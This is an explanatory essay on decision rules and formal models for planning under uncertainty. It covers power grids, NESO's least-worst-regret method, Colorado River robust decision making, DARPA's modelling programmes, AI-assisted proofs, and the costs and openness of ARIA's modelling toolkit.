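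Few fields suit formal risk models as well as aviation and nuclear power. Every airliner with ACAS Xa will use the same kind of table, and the motion of an aircraft over the next 30 seconds follows well-known physics. Reactors come in a few main designs, with pumps and valves that engineers have tested for decades. Power grids share some of these advantages. An epidemiologist facing a new virus has no tested components or long record to work from, and people may change their behaviour once they hear the forecast.

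Both industries also have a regulator that pays for modelling or makes operators do it. The FAA ran the ACAS X programme and sponsored Jeannin's proof. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the 1975 assessment, and the NRC paid for the 1990 one. The NRC's rules also give every American operator a reason to keep a risk model up to date. Most drug manufacturers and water companies would have to decide for themselves whether such a model was worth the expense.

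## Planning power, water and connected infrastructure under uncertainty

Grid operators and water authorities already use models that allow for uncertainty when making decisions such as which power stations to run tomorrow or which lines to build for the next 40 years. In both cases, the model only calculates the cost of each option under different futures, and someone still needs a rule for choosing one.

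### Which power stations to start

Many power stations take hours to start, so an operator has to decide the day before which ones to have running. Engineers call this unit commitment. The usual method takes a forecast of demand, adds a fixed reserve and finds the cheapest schedule. Robust unit commitment starts from a set D of possible demands and finds the schedule that costs least if the worst of them occurs:

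min over schedules x of [ start-up cost of x + max over d in D of (cheapest way to meet d using x) ]

The operator fixes only the schedule in advance and can still adjust each station's output once demand is known. The set D of demands usually gives each place a range and limits how many places can be far from their forecasts at once. In each round, software proposes a schedule, searches D for the demand that would make it most expensive, and adds that demand to a list before trying again.

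An invented example shows what this can add. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's peak hour is 100 megawatts in a northern town and 100 in a southern one, and either could need 20 more. A northern station that will run anyway can produce 250 megawatts, but the line to the south carries only 110. The station's 50 spare megawatts would cover both increases, but if the south needs 120, the line limit leaves it 10 short. At £5,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand, that shortfall would cost £50,000 over the hour. A small southern station would cost £8,000 to start and £1,000 to run for the hour, so the robust method starts it.

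The robust schedule can cost more on average. If southern demand passed 110 megawatts on only one day in ten, by 5 megawatts each time, shortages would cost an average of £2,500 a day, much less than starting the extra station every day. An operator who narrowed the south's range from 20 megawatts to 10 would leave the station off. Choosing the set therefore involves some of the judgments about likelihood that probabilities would otherwise express.

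Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and coauthors from Georgia Tech and ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, tested the method on data from that grid in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* (2013). In simulation, the robust schedules cost less on average than schedules with the usual reserves. Their costs also varied much less from one simulated day to another, largely because the robust schedules avoided more shortages.

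The paper came second for a 2015 energy prize from INFORMS, the professional body for operations research, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE’s research recognized internationally by INFORMS* (2015). In a notice carried by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, ISO New England called the savings "sizable" and said it was putting the method into practice in its Do Not Exceed scheme. That scheme sets the highest output the grid can safely take from each wind farm, a narrower task than choosing which power stations to run the next day.

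The 2013 model also assumes that the operator learns the whole day's demand at once, which is more foresight than a real operator has. Suppose a station can raise its output by only 30 megawatts an hour, and demand may jump by 60 megawatts at six o'clock. An operator who knew at four whether the jump was coming could start raising output in time, but a real operator finds out at six. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* models demand as becoming known hour by hour, and shows that this matters when stations change output slowly and demand varies a lot.

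### Which power lines to build

Grid operators can correct a poor schedule of power stations the next day, but a transmission line is much harder to undo. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) recommends which lines to build and when. If there are too few lines, NESO has to pay some generators to switch off and others, nearer to the demand, to replace them. It estimates these costs under several scenarios for the future energy system but doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

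It has then chosen between options by least-worst regret. An option's regret in a scenario is the amount by which it costs more than the cheapest option in that scenario. If Cᵢ(x) is the cost of option x in scenario i, then

Rᵢ(x) = Cᵢ(x) − min over all options z of Cᵢ(z)

and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) gives an example with two projects, each of which can go ahead at full speed or wait. The table shows costs in millions of pounds, with regrets in brackets.

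| Plan | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 now, project 2 waits | 149 (102) | 100 (35) | 145 (10) | 102 |
| Project 1 waits, project 2 now | 98 (51) | 65 (0) | 140 (5) | 51 |
| Both now | 200 (153) | 98 (33) | 135 (0) | 153 |
| Both wait | 47 (0) | 68 (3) | 150 (15) | 15 |

Under the rule, both should wait. (NESO misprints the regret of 10 as 5, which does not affect the choice.) The decision covers only the coming year, so planners can choose differently later.

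A planner who minimised the worst cost instead of the worst regret would start project 2 now, because scenario C is expensive whatever anyone builds and would dominate the decision. Starting project 2 would save £10m in that scenario but cost an extra £51m in scenario A. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count it as an advantage of regret that it gives weight to scenarios in which the choice makes a difference. Regret also cancels any cost that is the same for every option. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, for example, an electricity planner does not need to know how much the pipes will cost.

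Planners also like the rule because it needs no probabilities. Whether British homes will use hydrogen or heat pumps depends partly on what future ministers decide, and a public body may be reluctant to guess. Its recommendations can be worth a lot of money to particular firms, so a fixed procedure protects it from accusations of favouritism.

### A project that nobody builds

The rule's oddest weakness is that an option can affect the result even if the planner rejects it. Anderson and Zachary show this with three projects whose combined cost is the sum of their individual costs. Negative numbers are savings.

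| Project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If X and Y are the only options, the rule selects both, with a worst regret of 1. If Z is also an option, the rule selects only Y, even though X and Y have not changed and Z is not built.

This happens because of scenario C. Without Z, the best plan in that scenario is to build Y alone, which saves 2. Building X and Y saves 1, so its regret is 1. With Z available, the best plan is Y and Z, which saves 4, and the regret of building X and Y rises to 3. Building Y alone now has the lowest worst-case regret, which is 2. A firm could therefore try to stop a rival's project by proposing one of its own that it never expected to build. Anderson and Zachary warn about this but do not report that any firm has done it.

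Averaging across the scenarios avoids the problem. If the three scenarios are equally likely, X saves a third of a unit on average, Y saves one unit and Z loses a third of a unit, so a planner builds X and Y whether or not anyone proposes Z. However, the planner has to supply probabilities, and this is hard to avoid. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, any rule based on regrets whose choices do not depend on rejected options is equivalent to minimising the average cost under some set of probabilities.

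They suggest a compromise in which planners compare likelihoods without putting numbers on them. A planner might say only that a very cold winter is no more likely than an ordinary one. If an option's regret is 10 in the ordinary winter and 100 in the cold one, the plain rule uses only the 100. Under the compromise, the cold winter's probability is at most a half, so the option is judged by its highest possible average regret, which is 55.

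### Two scenarios out of nineteen

The other well-known criticism is that a few extreme scenarios can determine the answer. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examined how National Grid, then the system operator, advised the government on how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20.

An extra megawatt of capacity costs £49,000 a year and prevents £17,000 of damage in every hour when supply would otherwise fall short. In a single scenario, it is therefore worth adding capacity until the expected shortage falls to 49,000 / 17,000, or about 2.9 hours a year. Scenarios with higher demand need more capacity to reach that point.

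National Grid considered 19 scenarios and variants, and the least-worst-regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts. Only a low-demand variant and a cold-winter variant determined that answer, and neither was among the five main scenarios. National Grid could have revised the other 17 considerably without changing the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Zachary proves that two scenarios always suffice when the planner is choosing a single quantity and the cost curves bend upwards, as they do here.

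Choosing which projects to build is different because each project is either built in full or not at all, so more scenarios can affect the result. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, with three projects and five scenarios, the rule selects no projects. Removing any one scenario makes the rule select at least one project, and each removal leads to a different selection.

In the capacity case the flaw did little harm. National Grid recommended 47.9 gigawatts. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability leads to 48.0, and doing the same with only the five main ones leads to 47.7. Zachary attributes this agreement to the shape of the cost curves and the fairly even spacing of the scenarios, so it can't be relied on elsewhere. Still, the rule gave a sensible answer to a real question despite its serious theoretical faults, and its critics should have to show where it has led to a bad investment.

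### A change of 0.04 per cent

NESO came to doubt the rule and commissioned a review by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash and the University of Edinburgh, whose team included Zachary. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, called least-worst regret "sub-optimal" for large infrastructure projects and recommended robust Bayesian analysis. This method calculates each option's average cost under many different sets of probabilities and counts how often each option is cheapest.

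It would again favour waiting on both projects in NESO's example. That plan has the lowest average cost under about 79 per cent of all possible weightings of the three scenarios, including every weighting that gives scenario A a probability of at least 17 per cent. This is more useful to a minister than "the worst regret is £15m", because the minister can ask whether scenario A is that likely.

Palmer and colleagues tried both methods on figures representative of an earlier network plan, with five projects, 32 possible combinations and four scenarios. Least-worst regret selected all five projects, as did robust Bayesian analysis, in which that combination was cheapest under 99.4 per cent of the weightings. The team then raised the cost of that combination in one scenario by £10m, or 0.04 per cent, and both methods left out one of the projects. The remaining four projects were cheapest under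 only 57 per cent of the weightings, and all five were cheapest under most of the rest.

So the recommended method did not make the choice more stable. It did show that the result was nearly a tie, but an analyst could also have seen this by comparing the worst regrets. The most likely expected regrets of the two leading plans were £2.6m and £2.9m, on total costs of around £25bn, so it hardly mattered which one NESO picked, even if a tiny change in an input could reverse the choice.

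The percentages are also easy to misread. A plan that comes out best under 57 per cent of weightings has a 57 per cent chance of being best only if every weighting is equally plausible, and nobody has grounds for believing that. In the altered example, a planner who thinks one particular scenario has a probability of at least 40 per cent would get 84 per cent instead of 57. Palmer and colleagues suggest telling ministers and the public something like "90% confidence in this being the best option". It would be better to publish the beliefs under which the choice changes and leave out the word "confidence".

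### What NESO does now

The practical reason for the review is that NESO is replacing its range of near-term scenarios with a single planned pathway for where Britain should build power stations and other energy infrastructure. Least-worst regret compares options across scenarios, so it is of little use when there is only one. Adopting one pathway does not make the future more certain, so planners still have to test what happens when costs, dates or demand differ from the plan.

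The March 2025 method for NESO's transitional network plan kept the old rule and added safeguards. If only one scenario justifies a project, staff investigate what drives the result and may downgrade the project. They also rerun the rule with different scenario weights. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the unweighted rule's choice is never the cheapest on average, whatever the scenarios' probabilities, so NESO's description of that rule as treating all scenarios as equally likely is not quite right.

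In April 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), the method for a long-term plan of the electricity, gas and hydrogen networks. Ofgem (2026) expects the plan by December 2028, looking ahead to 2050. One condition in Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) gives NESO until the end of 2027 to submit a framework for testing whether its choices survive credible changes in costs, delivery dates and market conditions. NESO should not carry out that part of the process until Ofgem approves the framework. A change of 0.04 per cent was enough to alter the selection in the review's example, so the lack of an approved framework matters for decisions that Ofgem expects to involve billions of pounds.

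NESO still uses least-worst regret for generating capacity, but adds a "risk premium" to the result by hand. A panel of independent experts explains why in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). NESO now represents more of the uncertainty with probability distributions and runs fewer scenarios through the rule, so it needs the premium to keep the same level of reliability as before. For the winter of 2027–28, the premium was 0.4 of the 5.0 gigawatts NESO recommended buying. At the old price of £49,000 a megawatt, it would cost about £20m a year.

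This is good evidence that planners still need a sound decision rule even when they model uncertainty better. NESO improved its description of the risks, and a rule that responds mainly to extremes then produced a lower capacity figure than NESO wanted. The panel supports the premium for now but wants a formal basis for it. It also asks the government to review the official reliability standard of three hours of expected shortage a year, because ministers and NESO have in practice bought more security than it requires.

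The panel notes that NESO's incentives also favour buying too much capacity, because a blackout would damage its reputation while it pays none of the cost of the excess. The panel found no sign that NESO had substantially exploited this. Exploitation would be easier to detect if the decision rule openly stated the cost of the extra caution.

### When a flood crosses from one network to another

NESO's models represent the electricity system mostly on its own, but a flood at a substation can also stop water pumps and cut off phone service. The Climate Resilience Demonstrator, or CReDo, began in 2021 as part of Britain's National Digital Twin programme to study these knock-on failures. Anglian Water, BT and UK Power Networks contributed data on their sites in part of eastern England and on the connections between them. Researchers combined this data with simulated floods to trace how a failure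 at one company's site would affect the others.

An example with invented numbers shows the value of joining the models. Suppose a flood wall around a substation costs £1m and would save the electricity company £0.6m in expected damage. It would also save the water company £0.7m, because the substation powers its pumps. The electricity company's own figures give it no reason to build the wall, and the water company may not know that its pumps depend on the substation. With a shared model, the companies can see that the wall is worth £1.3m to them together and agree to split the bill.

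Sharing the data was a large part of the work. Maps of critical sites are commercially sensitive and a security risk, so the companies gave theirs to a secure computing facility. The public version of the tool uses made-up data. The companies also lacked good records of how likely a given depth of water was to disable a given site, so researchers asked the companies' experts for estimates, and any ranking of sites depends on those estimates.

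Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, took the project over in 2022 and has worked on extending it to other hazards, such as extreme heat. The evidence for CReDo's benefit so far comes from simulated floods. Measuring that benefit in practice would require companies to protect different sites because of the joint model and then have fewer failures in a real flood, which could take many years.

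### The Colorado River

In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts reverse the usual order of planning by starting with a plan. They run it through thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail, then test changes to the plan against those conditions. They do not need to assign probabilities to the futures.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a study of the Colorado River Basin, which supplies water to seven US states and Mexico. David Groves and colleagues at RAND describe the work in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013). They ran the bureau's existing simulation of the river and its reservoirs with many combinations of river flow sequences, demand levels and operating rules.

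The analysis reduced thousands of simulations to a few thresholds. Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, was in danger of falling below a critical level if the river's flow averaged under 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and under 13 million during an eight-year stretch. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The upper states failed to deliver the water they owed downstream only in drier conditions, with a long-term average below 13.8 million and an eight-year stretch below 11.2 million.

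Planners learned from this that Lake Mead could get into trouble even if flows fell no lower than in recent decades, while the upper states' problem required a drier climate than the recent record. The result also gave them something to monitor. Since 2000 the river's natural flow has averaged roughly 12.4 million acre-feet a year, well within the range that endangers the lake, and in 2022 Lake Mead fell to its lowest level since it was first filling in the 1930s. The study had identified the right weakness, but that did not make the states agree on who should use less water.

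A single strange scenario affects robust decision making less than it affects least-worst regret, because one more future among thousands changes little. But if analysts include many dry futures, a plan will fail in a larger share of the simulations, and that share does not measure how likely the plan is to fail on the real river. The thresholds are safer to use because they describe how the system behaves rather than how the analysts sampled it.

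### Do people choose better?

All these methods assume that planners who see the uncertainty will make better decisions. Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017). They asked participants to explore a large set of strategies with a computer tool and recommend one for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. The tool presented the future as scenarios to some participants and as a forecast to others.

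Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were more likely to choose strategies that did reasonably well across the whole range of futures. The researchers think this was mainly because these participants paid more attention to the worst futures.

That shows an effect on decisions, but whether the decisions improved depends on how likely those worst futures are. A strategy that protects against a collapse in fish stocks is worthwhile if the chance of collapse is one in five, but probably not if it is one in a thousand. Scenarios without probabilities might simply make people more cautious, much as least-worst regret does.

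An experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions, because the task had a right answer. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), participants chose between paying to treat roads against ice and risking a larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Those who received the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who received only a predicted temperature. This is encouraging for planners who have trustworthy probabilities, as road managers usually do, but less helpful to someone planning for the 2050s. Neither experiment involved professional planners with real budgets and several employers to satisfy.

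### Where exact definitions would have helped

Most of the gains in these cases came from ordinary optimisation and simulation. Robust unit commitment needs a well-defined set of demands and a fast solver, and New England's operator did not need a new modelling language to use it. The Colorado analysts ran an existing simulator thousands of times, and a spreadsheet can do the robust Bayesian calculation for a small set of projects. ARIA's language would let modellers store a set of distributions in the model, but NESO's difficulty has been deciding what to do with such a set.

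CReDo needed shared semantics more, because three companies had to describe their sites and connections in compatible terms before software could trace a failure from one network to the next. Even so, agreed data formats and a common list of sites were enough. Exact semantics for the dynamics would start to matter if the companies wanted to replace one flood or power model with another without checking every connection by hand.

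A less obvious use for a formal language is to write down decision rules, and the review for NESO shows why this would help. In words, Palmer and colleagues define regret as an option's cost in one scenario minus the lowest cost of that same option in any scenario. The formula next to this definition correctly subtracts the cost of the cheapest option in the same scenario. A reader who followed the words would get worst regrets of 49, 75, 102 and 103 for the four plans in NESO's example and choose the plan with the lowest, which starts project 1 now and lets project 2 wait. Under the correct formula, that plan's worst regret is almost seven times that of waiting on both projects. If the rule were a short program that anyone could run, there would be only one definition to follow.

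Exact definitions may matter more as AI agents take over routine planning studies. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built an agent that runs power-flow software and tested it with models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on tasks at six levels of difficulty. It solved only the two easiest levels, on grids of 100 and 1,000 connection points. Some failures were caused by the software, which ran too slowly on larger grids, rather than the language models. A newer version of the software already handles the easy tasks on 10,000 connection points.

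One failure was the kind that formal tools are good at preventing. The task was to find every place on the grid that could take a new load with both active and reactive power. In half of its attempts, the DeepSeek version left out the reactive power. It detected the mistake and reran the study with the right load, but the software returned the old, wrong answer because it stored results under a label that did not include reactive power, so both studies had the same label. A system that derived the label from the complete definition of the model would have run the new study. An engineer who received only the final list of sites would have had no easy way to tell that it was for a load without reactive power.

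## The cost of building, maintaining and sharing the models

Exact definitions would have helped in several of these planning cases, but writing and updating them costs money. Before ARIA's programme began, DARPA, the American agency behind HACMS, started two programmes to speed up scientific modelling. Neither aimed to certify an AI system, so they give some idea of what such models cost when no safety proof is required.

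The DARPA program World Modelers dealt with problems such as famine, where harvests, prices and fighting affect one another. According to DARPA's *World Modelers*, the program aimed to join dozens of models through thousands of connections and produce projections within weeks or even hours. Analysts needed months or years to study much simpler systems. One contractor, the American Institutes for Research (AIR), built 13 models of food security and conflict in East Africa, according to its *DARPA World Modelers*. One model predicted crop yields, and another used those predictions to predict malnutrition.

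The programme mostly linked models without examining their contents. In a talk about the tools, DARPA's Joshua Elliott described Dojo, which stored each model in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Joining existing models this way takes little work because nobody has to rewrite them, but the software has no access to the equations inside. Suppose the crop model already subtracts the grain that farmers keep for seed, and the malnutrition model subtracts it again. Both programs would run without an error, but the forecast would show too little food.

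### From a paper to a model

DARPA's later ASKEM programme tried to make the contents of models visible. Its call for proposals, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), reported that dozens of opaque Covid simulators had appeared in early 2020 and that, even in the best cases, modellers could need weeks to change and retest their code.

An epidemiologist using ASKEM's workbench, Terarium, starts by uploading a scientific paper. According to DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System*, the software then extracts the model and its parameter values. A second program, described in Gyori Lab's *MIRA*, represents the model as a set of templates, each a type of event with blanks to fill in. The standard epidemic model in DARPA ASKEM's documentation needs only two templates, infection at the rate β × S × I and recovery at the rate γ × I, where S and I are the numbers of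 susceptible and infected people.

The software can derive the equations from these, such as dI/dt = βSI − γI for infected people, as CatColab does with a Petri net. It can also list the events that one model includes and another leaves out. In April 2020, an American research institute was comparing Covid models by their forecasts and by descriptions in words. *An algebraic framework for structured epidemic modelling* argues that such summaries cannot show precisely how the models differ in structure.

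Templates make a model easy to extend. According to DARPA ASKEM, a user can ask in plain English to split the model into Boston and New York, and a language model writes the code. The call for proposals gives a larger example with four stages of disease, eight demographic groups and 50 states, which makes 4 × 8 × 50 = 1,600 variables. Typing the equations for them by hand would take days and probably introduce mistakes. The model also contains 400 groups of people (8 × 50), and if any group can infect any other, there are 160,000 infection rates. Software can write a line for each rate, but somebody still has to measure the rates or find a defensible way to guess them.

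Extraction can also go wrong when the equations are right. Suppose infected people leave the infected group at the rate gI, a share k of them recover fully, and the rest have lasting symptoms. The infected group loses gI, and the other two groups gain kgI and (1 − k)gI. Software could read this as people moving between groups, or as infected people vanishing while new people appear in the other groups. Both readings give the same equations and the same forecast, until somebody runs a random simulation of individuals. Under the second reading, a person can vanish before a replacement appears, so the total population drifts. Terarium includes a solver that looks for outputs that break a stated rule, such as a constant population, but the user has to think of the rule.

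### Fifty times faster

DARPA planned better tests of these tools than most software gets. An independent team would extract a model from papers and code by hand and record the time, and the developers would then do the same job with their tools. After 18 months, the evaluators would compare complete modelling jobs done with and without the workbench. They would also time how long a new owner took to work with another person's model, which is a sensible measure of upkeep. *Evaluation Scenario 1*, one team's solutions to a January 2023 evaluation, covers how a population's age structure affects an epidemic in a simple model.

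The table gives the speed-ups that DARPA wanted, along with what it said ASKEM's small predecessor, ASKE, had achieved.

| Task | Achieved in ASKE | Target, phase 1 | Target, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a model from papers or code | Not measured | 10 times | 50 times |
| Change or extend a model | 10 times | 50 times | Over 200 times |
| Build a simulator to test the model and predict with it | Not measured | 50 times | Over 200 times |
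| Any of these, after a handover to a new owner | Not measured | 10 times | 50 times |

The figures are broad categories. "10 times" covers any job that used to take days to weeks and now takes hours to days. Neither DARPA's programme summary (*ASKEM*) nor the workbench's documentation reports how much time modellers actually saved. In the early component tests, the developers used their own tools, and an epidemiologist new to the software would have been slower.

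Some evidence suggests that the earlier tools were useful. DARPA (2021) reports that the software company Galois used its part of ASKE to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions. Local planners could then judge, without needing any proof about an AI system, which models best estimated the pandemic's effect on intensive-care beds and ventilators.

Even if ASKEM met its targets, a health agency would see a smaller overall speedup. Suppose that adapting a model takes 20 working days, with 12 spent finding equations and writing code and 8 spent obtaining data and having experts review the result. Doing the first part fifty times faster would cut the total to 8.24 days, making the whole job 2.4 times faster. Even if software did the first part instantly, the whole job would be only 2.5 times faster.

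### What is left of the tools

Uncharted Software, Terarium's developer, received a $19.3m contract that ran to January 2026 for its share of the work on ASKEM, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project*. Several other teams also had contracts, so the whole programme cost more, possibly much more.

Terarium's public code has been read-only since 7 April 2025, nine months before that contract was due to end, according to the archive notice on DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium*. The licence allows anyone to copy the code and continue developing it, and some of the people and ideas have moved to other projects. For example, the Topos Institute, one of the teams that DARPA (2022) selected for ASKEM, now develops CatColab. But the gap that ASKEM was supposed to fill remained in July 2026, when the presentation *Composable disease modelling* (2026) reported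 that no toolkit yet connected the community's epidemic tools into a composable system for responding to outbreaks. The presentation describes an attempt to build one.

World Modelers may have lasted somewhat better. AIR reports, on an undated page, that the Gates Foundation is continuing to develop the open-source infrastructure and that the American aid agency USAID uses some of the models to monitor food security. USAID shut down in July 2025, so its use of the models has probably ended.

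A modeller who has seen this happen has good reason to keep using ordinary code. Experts in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) see the same problem. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 of them what limits adoption in industry. About 70 per cent blamed engineers' lack of training, and about two-thirds said academic tools had limitations and lacked professional maintenance. A similar share said the methods did not fit how companies design products.

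Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 people for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*. Respondents generally found formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use and saw scalability and skills as major obstacles. Both surveys reached mainly people who already knew the subject, so they provide little evidence about engineers who looked at formal methods once and gave up. Both also concern software and hardware verification, and scientists may be harder to persuade. A failed proof in a chip design can save a company from a recall, while an epidemiologist usually gets no extra credit for a formal model. *Composable disease modelling* acknowledges that many epidemiologists may not know category theory or Julia, the programming language it uses, and offers workshops and interactive notebooks to help.

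### Fermat in eleven days

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove software correct. Klein and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the proof for this operating system kernel took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Designing and writing the code had taken about two. When proofs took that much work, only the most critical software was worth proving correct.

Pure mathematics offers a more recent comparison. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long. One part of it is the odd order theorem, whose original proof takes up about 255 pages, and a team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to put that part into a form that a computer could check. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had done this for the entire classification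 in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In September Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a project on the same theorem in 2024, with funding for five years, and expected to cover only part of the proof in that time.

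Dozens of agents use a lot of computing, so a proof that takes only days can still be expensive. Even so, a research group that could never have afforded 20 person-years of work can now reasonably ask for a proof.

Translating an existing simulator into a formal language should bring a similar saving, because the agent can check its work against the original program's output. ARIA points to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At £100,000 a year including overheads, that labour would cost about £4,000 to £37,000. A saving of that size would let many laboratories translate old models they would otherwise leave alone. But an accurate translation reproduces the original's mistakes, so a formal version of CovidSim would still start the British epidemic too late.

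Writing a new model is harder to automate, because there is no original to match. Google's system wrote 14 programs that beat a strong combined forecast of Covid admissions, but it had a clear score to optimize. Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written mechanistic models in more realistic conditions, where the data cover only part of the system and the model has to serve several purposes. They found problems ranging from poor models to incorrect code.

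Newer AI systems write better code than those available to Guan's team in February, but even perfect code cannot make up for missing data. Suppose a hospital admits 200 patients. There may have been 10,000 infections, with 2 per cent needing a bed, or 20,000, with 1 per cent needing one. A model built on either assumption fits the admissions exactly, but the two give different estimates of how many people are still susceptible, and so of how likely a second wave is. Testing blood samples from the public would show which assumption is right.

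### Measurements, experts and upkeep

The 2024 US National Academies study *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* found that engineers and scientists who use AI and data-driven models lack standards for reporting how they verified and validated their models, and pay too little attention to how confident they should be in the results. It also concluded that these checks have to continue throughout a digital twin's life, because traditional methods mostly suit a model built once for a known purpose, while a twin changes whenever its data, its software, the physical asset or the decision at hand changes.

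This makes validation a running cost, as the town's water tank illustrates. Suppose households' daily use typically varies by 20 per cent around its average, and each day's use is independent of the others. To estimate the average to within 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs about 384 days of readings. If the town is growing by 2 per cent a year, the estimate will be out of date almost as soon as it is precise enough. Estimating to within 5 per cent would take only about two months, and is probably the better choice for most decisions about pumps.

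Validation costs far more when it requires experiments on people. ASKE's tools helped researchers at Harvard Medical School choose candidate Covid drugs for laboratory tests, and DARPA reported positive early results for vitamin D. Jolliffe, Holt and colleagues (2022) then ran a trial with about 6,200 people in Britain and found that offering vitamin D tests and supplements did not reduce infections over six months. The trial tested prevention, so it does not rule out vitamin D as a treatment. Software can shorten the list of candidates, but researchers still have to recruit people for trials.

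Expert review also still takes a lot of time, and AI may increase the demand for it. ARIA expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to read. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 2,000 assumptions needs about nine weeks. A formal language can reduce this work considerably. In the epidemic model with 400 groups, the reviewer can check the template for infection once instead of reading 400 copies, and spend the time saved on the contact rates.

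Reviewers should also read the AI system's conclusions. When Tsybina and colleagues tested AI agents on grid studies, the agents sometimes picked the wrong figures from the output of a correct calculation, and the recommendations they added did not always match the solver's numbers. Failed attempts used more computing than successful ones. On the smallest grid, a correct answer took about 17,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and a wrong one took 27,000 to 39,000, because the agent kept trying to repair its mistake.

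The language itself also needs upkeep. In June 2025, ARIA planned for the new machine-learning organisation to take over maintenance of the toolkit's code in August or September 2027. ARIA later cancelled that organisation's award, which left the toolkit without its planned maintainer. The revised thesis of May 2026 lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions ARIA is still trying to answer. After what happened to Terarium, a cautious laboratory might want those answers before it moves ten years of models into the new language.

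### Open tools and private models

Scientists can check and reuse a model only if they can see it, and many developers do not share theirs. Of the five earlier AI agents for power grids that Tsybina and colleagues examined, only one came with both code and data. Incomplete sharing of code and data was the main obstacle to finding out what the others could really do.

There are also legitimate reasons for secrecy. Software can search a formal model, which makes it much more useful than a vague description in a journal article, including to someone with bad intentions. A model that a grid operator uses to find which two failures would black out a city could also help a saboteur find them. Ammann's proposed test of whether a virus's proteins could let it into human cells might, if it worked, help someone design a virus that passes.

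Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI wanted to keep the models private. Gabin, who co-wrote a detailed explanation of davidad's plan, commented that the formal models "don't need to be open and public, and probably shouldn't be". He worried that people would steal a model, but thought publication might be acceptable if training an AI system in it was too expensive for any other group. That exception would last only as long as training stayed expensive. He also accepted that secrecy would make it harder to bring in researchers and cooperate internationally, which is a serious drawback for a project that needs experts from every field it models.

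ARIA's toolkit is open source or permissively licensed by default, while applications may contain proprietary or sensitive parts. ARIA had planned stricter rules for machine learning. Its June 2025 call required the winner to work in a secure environment and to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and algorithmic ideas from leaks, because the technology could be misused to cause harm. ARIA now expects general-purpose AI models to supply most of the capabilities the project was meant to develop. It has no control over who else uses those models, so secrecy around its own project would probably have protected little.

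Making the language open and letting each owner decide whether to share their models is a sensible compromise for security. It helps science less, because researchers may get an excellent language but few tested models written in it. ARIA is interested in cryptographic methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, that would let an outsider confirm that a certificate is valid without seeing the sensitive details. A regulator might accept such a certificate from a drug manufacturer, but a biologist would learn almost nothing from it about how the manufacturer's process works.

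Hidden details can also undermine a guarantee about several systems together. Two electricity companies could each prove that its feeder to a town fails on no more than 3 per cent of days, without revealing where its cables run. The town would not learn that both cables lie in the same trench, where one accident could cut both. For critical infrastructure, a secure facility like the one the CReDo companies used is probably better than publication or cryptography, because a trusted analyst can look at everything at once. The companies have to pay for the facility and agree on the analyst.

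### What else the money could buy

ARIA has committed about £32m to the toolkit, counting its original software call and the £18m from the cancelled award. The same sum would employ 64 scientific modellers for five years at £100,000 a year each.

Suppose instead that the toolkit saves each regular user ten working days a year, worth about £4,350, or nearly £22,000 over five years. It would then need about 1,500 regular users to match the cost, or about 1,900 if upkeep comes to £2m a year. These savings are invented, and the sum ignores any benefit to AI safety, which is ARIA's main reason for spending the money. But the required number of users is not absurd, given that Hatfield-Dodds's testing library has around a million. That library, however, is a free add-on to a language programmers already know, which makes it much easier to adopt than a new way of writing models.

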